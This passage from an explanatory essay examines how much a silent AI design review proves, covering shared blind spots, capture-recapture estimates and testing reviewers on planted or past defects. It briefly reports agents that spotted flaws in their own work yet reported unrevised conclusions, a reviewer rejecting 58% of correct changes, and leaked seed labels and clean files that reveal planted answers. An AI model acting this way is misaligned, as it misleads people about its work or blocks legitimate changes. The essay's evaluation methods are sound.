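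Out of 1,000 designs like this, 500 lack the decision. The reviewer reports the omission in 312 of them and misses it in the other 188. It also reports nothing for the 500 complete designs. The decision is therefore missing from 188 of the 688 designs without a finding, or 27%. In general, if p is the probability of the omission before the review and r is the reviewer's recall, the probability after a silent review is

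p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

If the reviewer can also read the drafting conversation, r is 94.8% and the probability falls to 5%. If the flaw is a broken agreement that the document does not show, r is close to zero and the probability stays at 50%.

Small risks also add up. If a design should contain ten agreed decisions and each has a 10% chance of being missing, a reviewer's silence about them lowers each chance to 4%. But if the omissions are independent, there is still a 34% chance that at least one is missing.

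A long review can still omit a subject entirely. Farrag's reviewer returned about 23 findings per report, and a developer who has worked through that many may easily assume that the reviewer considered everything.

### Why repeating the review helps less than expected

All three runs missed 43 of Farrag's 141 omitted decisions, or 30%. They all found 79, and only 19 turned up in some runs but not others. If each run missed 37.6% of the omitted decisions and the runs were independent, all three would miss only 0.376³, or about 5%, which is seven or eight decisions.

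The reviewer therefore finds some omissions almost every time and misses others almost every time, which averages out to a recall of 62.4%. In the example above, one silent run lowers the probability of a missing decision to 27%, and three silent runs would lower it only to 23%. If the runs were independent, three would lower it to 5%.

Farrag also found that when two runs had missed the same omission, the third run found it in only 11 of 140 cases, while a reviewer with the drafting conversation found it in 121. Some omissions count more than once because each run took a turn as the third. More information therefore helped far more than another attempt. A different reviewer helped a little, as the five-stage review with the MiMo model found seven of the 43 omissions that all three runs had missed.

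Repeating a code review can still be worth the money. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a study by Zeng and colleagues in which combining several reviews of 1,000 pull requests raised F1 by up to 44%. F1 also rises when false alarms are removed, so the figure doesn't show how many flaws none of the reviews found.

The pattern in Farrag's data is a problem for teams that repeat a review until it finds nothing new. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a project that stopped reviewing under this rule, and acknowledges that the inspecting model came from the same family as the model that wrote the specifications and the checklist. Such a reviewer may stop finding flaws because the remaining ones are flaws it cannot detect.

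### Estimating the total from two reviews

Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many deer live in a forest. They catch n₁ animals, mark them and release them, and later catch n₂ animals, of which m have a mark. If marked animals are as common in the second catch as in the whole population N, then m/n₂ = n₁/N, and so

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This method is called capture–recapture. In a review, the first reviewer's findings correspond to the marked animals, and m is the number of flaws that both reviewers find. A large overlap suggests that few flaws remain unfound.

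In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) trace the use of capture-recapture in software to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial defects before testing and treating them as the marked animals. A year later, Basin instead used two testers and treated the defects found by the first as the marked ones. Eick and colleagues applied the method to design inspections in the early 1990s. They didn't know how many defects their documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

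Briand and colleagues compared the estimates with the known number of faults in requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough to use. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software reviews don't fully meet its assumptions.

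#### The estimate on planted errors

Song's experiment allows a direct check with AI reviewers, since he knew the true total. The builder's model matched 56 planted errors, GPT-5.4 matched 64, and they had 35 in common. The formula gives

56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102

There were 150 errors. The two reviewers had together found 85, which left 65, but a team using the formula would have expected about 17 to remain.

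Farrag's counts allow the same check for each kind of defect. The table compares the combined findings of three document-only reviews with those of the five-stage review by the same Claude model. It uses Chapman's small-sample correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which also works when the reviewers share no findings.

| Planted defects | Total planted | Found by at least one side | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
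|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song, all kinds | 150 | 85 | 102 | 17 | 65 |
| Farrag, visible errors | 141 | 131 | 131 | 0 | 10 |
| Farrag, omitted decisions | 141 | 107 | 111 | 4 | 34 |
| Farrag, broken agreements | 141 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 138 |

The last row is extreme because Farrag had selected conflicts that document-only reviewers did not notice. It still shows the method's basic weakness, which is that a flaw neither reviewer can see adds nothing to n₁, n₂ or m and so cannot affect the estimate.

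#### Why the estimate is too low

The formula assumes that one review finding a flaw does not make the other more likely to find it. Reviewers with shared blind spots break this assumption because they find and miss the same flaws. This makes the overlap m larger than chance would produce, and because the formula divides by m, its estimate of the total is too low.

The same thing happens when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a design has 100 obvious flaws and 100 subtle ones, and each of two reviewers finds 80% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 90 each. Even if their misses within each group are independent, they share 64 obvious flaws and one subtle one, so the estimate is 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125, when the true total is 200.

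False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each of Song's two reviewers had also returned 40 false alarms that the other did not, the raw counts would give 96 × 104 / 35, or about 285. A team therefore has to check the findings and decide which differently worded ones describe the same flaw before counting them.

*Context Engineering* (2026) applies the method to AI tools without allowing for shared blind spots. It calculates that two independent tools that each find 55% of defects will together find 80%, and expects two or three structured passes to capture nearly all defects. In its worked example, the builder found no defects and the auditor found 12. Chapman's formula gives a total of 12, which implies that none remain, but a reviewer that finds nothing provides no information about what the other missed.

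#### Using the estimate to decide on another review

A low estimate can still lead to the right decision. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects each. They measured how far the estimates were from the true total and how often the estimates would lead a team to decide correctly whether to inspect again. Chapman's formula led to the right decision most often, and did so more often than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice.

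The decision depends on the estimated share of flaws that the reviewers have found. For Song's pair, that is 85 of 102, or 83%. A team that required 70% would accept the result, although the true share was 57%. The estimate is therefore more useful for deciding to review again than for deciding to stop. If many flaws seem to remain after the team has removed the false alarms, another review is probably worthwhile, but if few seem to remain, the reviewers may just tend to miss the same flaws.

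There is also little experience of using the method in practice. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that most software research had evaluated the models and that reports of their use were still lacking.

### Measuring a team's own reviewer

Testing a reviewer on known flaws is a more direct way to estimate what it misses. The team plants the flaws it fears most in designs it understands well, then gives the reviewer those designs with the same instructions and documents as in a real review. For a forecasting service, the flaws might include a missing outcome record, a changed threshold or suppliers that share a port. The reviewer should also receive some unaltered copies.

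The team should decide in advance what will count as finding each flaw. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) did this for 25 pull requests with planted defects and five clean ones. Its author wrote a check for every defect before opening the pull request, and confirmed that the check flagged the altered code and not the original. Most of the defects broke a rule specific to the project, such as a ban on starting threads in the storage layer. A team's own rules suit such a test because no published benchmark covers them.

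Labels and files can reveal which errors were planted. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes planted claims whose labels contained the word "SEED", which a model scoring the results can understand. It also warns that a benchmark supplied clean versions of its files, so comparing them with the faulty versions reveals the planted defects. The reviewer should therefore work in a folder that contains only the copy under review.

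A small test gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the reviewer notices the missing outcome record in 15 of 20 altered designs, its recall is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 89%. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of the flaw, a review that didn't report the flaw would lower that chance to 20%, or between 10% and 32% across the recall interval. Running the reviewer three times on each design would not produce 60 separate observations, because runs on the same design tend to agree. The planted-defect result in *We Fixed the Scorer First* disappeared after correction for this kind of clustering.

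Clean copies are used to measure how often a reviewer rejects correct work. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, tested a system in which AI agents write their own tools for analysing X-ray data. Each new tool has to pass automatic checks and then a review by a model from a different provider. Of the 65 defects Zhou planted, 47 passed the automatic checks, and the reviewer rejected all but one of those. It also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, or 58%. If Zhou had tested it only on defects, the reviewer would have looked almost perfect.

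If 20 of every 100 changes that reach such a reviewer are faulty, only about 30% of its rejections are correct. But only about 1% of the changes it accepts are faulty, so its approval is strong evidence that a change is sound, unlike the approvals in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Because reviewers can differ this much, a team has good reason to measure its own. Zhou's planted defects may also have been easier to catch than a builder's real mistakes.

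Mills proposed using planted flaws to estimate the number of real ones as well. If the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, or 75%, and also finds nine real flaws, dividing 9 by 0.75 suggests that the design has 12 real flaws. Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and colleagues that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If the reviewer found only 45% of the real flaws, the design would have 20 of them.

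#### Testing on past mistakes

A team with a long project history can use past flaws instead of planting new ones. It can give the reviewer an old version of its system and count how many of the flaws people later fixed appear in the review.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 2,457 bugs from 20 open-source projects. All the bugs were present at the start of 2025, and maintainers fixed them over the next 18 months. The best reviewer found 20.8% of them. The agents found less than 1% when asked to examine a whole project in one session, and roughly ten times as many when the files were divided among many sessions. With more reasoning, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna found 17.3% of the bugs, up from 5.3%, and the cost for all 20 projects rose from $8 to $131.

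The agents' findings were more similar to one another than to the maintainers' fixes. The agents reported more local errors, such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a supported kind of input. Even within the same type of bug, two runs of Luna typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. Two reviewers can therefore agree closely and still miss most of the bugs a team later has to fix.

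### One full review of the delivery service

Suppose the service still has its four original flaws: conflicting timeouts, suppliers treated as independent, no handling of a stale feed, and no record of outcomes, which the manager and the builder had agreed to store. It also orders backup stock when the probability exceeds 0.3, although the manager had agreed to 0.5.

The team first has a fresh session of a capable model from another developer read only the document, paraphrase the design, and list its contradictions and gaps. This shows whether someone who missed the discussion could understand the service, and it keeps the builder's justifications out of the reviewer's context. The reviewer reports the two timeouts and asks what happens when the feed stops. In Farrag's study, a single reading like this took about 1.8 minutes. A team with time for only one review should give the reviewer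 the record as well.

In the review against the record, a model lists every decision the manager and the builder made, and the reviewer states where the design carries out each one. This review reports the wrong threshold and the missing outcome record. It probably takes little extra computing, but somebody has to keep the record up to date. Farrag suggests labelling each finding with the material needed to verify it, such as two passages in the design or one decision in the conversation, so that the developer knows where to look.

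Some subjects never came up in the conversation, so the team also asks direct questions about calibration and assumptions. It asks whether a later forecast can overwrite the probability that the service acted on, and what could make all three suppliers late in the same week. The reviewer has to name the component or data behind each answer, because a general assurance would not be useful. The answers reveal the shared port and show that the proposed outcome record would keep only the latest forecast. The questions take some thought to write the first time, but the team can reuse them.

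The reviewer may be wrong about any of this, so the team tests each finding that it can.

| Finding | Test |
|---|---|
| The timeouts conflict | Delay the feed's reply by one minute and see whether the service gives up |
| A stale feed goes unnoticed | Supply week-old data and see whether the service still makes forecasts |
| Later forecasts overwrite earlier ones | Store two forecasts for one delivery and try to read the first |
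| Suppliers are late together | Count the weeks in the factory's records when all three were late |

The first three tests take minutes once the software runs, and the builder can write them. The last test needs about two years of records, because the port closes in only one week in twenty. The team runs each software test before the repair, when it should fail, and again afterwards, when it should pass. The rest of the service should still work too, since a builder can also make a fault disappear by deleting the feature that contained it.

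The manager has to decide the remaining questions, because no test can settle whether 0.5 is still the right threshold, how long the service should wait for the feed, or whether protection against a port closure is worth the cost of more backup stock. People also have to read the findings that turn out to be wrong or trivial. At an assumed five minutes each, 23 findings take almost two hours to read, so people's time is likely to be the largest cost of the review.

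### Whether accepted findings lead to better systems

A finding improves the service only if somebody acts on it and the repair works. AI agents often fail to act on the flaws they find. Zhou cites a study of 800 agent runs on tasks from published papers. In 82.5% of the analyses, the agent identified a flaw in its own work but reported the unrevised conclusion anyway. In Zhou's own pipeline, a new tool enters the collection only after it passes the automatic checks and the reviewer approves it. The delivery team could similarly refuse to release the service while an accepted finding remains open.

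Agents that do act may make the wrong change. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined 14 groups of runs in which models debated each other or revised their own answers. How often they detected a problem varied more than tenfold between groups, but the most common outcome after detection was consistently a wrong correction. A separate reviewer with a specific finding and a test may do better.

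Correct findings can also have little practical value. A panel of models judged 85% of the bugs reported in *PROBE* to be real, and a manual check gave mostly the same results. Yet Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of these real bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Some may be serious faults that nobody has noticed, but many probably don't matter enough for anyone to fix.

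The evidence from human reviews has a similar gap. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites Fagan's 1976 study, in which inspection found 82% of the known defects in an IBM product, but notes that earlier studies measured how many defects reviews found without tracking the long-term effect on the software. A later literature review, cited by El Emam and Laitenberger, reported that inspections find 57% of defects on average.

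The most direct evidence on AI reviewers comes from code with hidden tests, where truthfully telling builders about a failure helped them complete more chains of requests. None of these studies follows an accepted finding from a design through to the performance of the finished system. Farrag explicitly leaves open the quality of the resulting system and the cost of developers' time.

A team can collect some of this evidence itself by checking each later failure against the old reviews. If the factory runs out of parts, the team can look up whether a reviewer reported the cause, whether anyone accepted the finding, and whether the repair worked.
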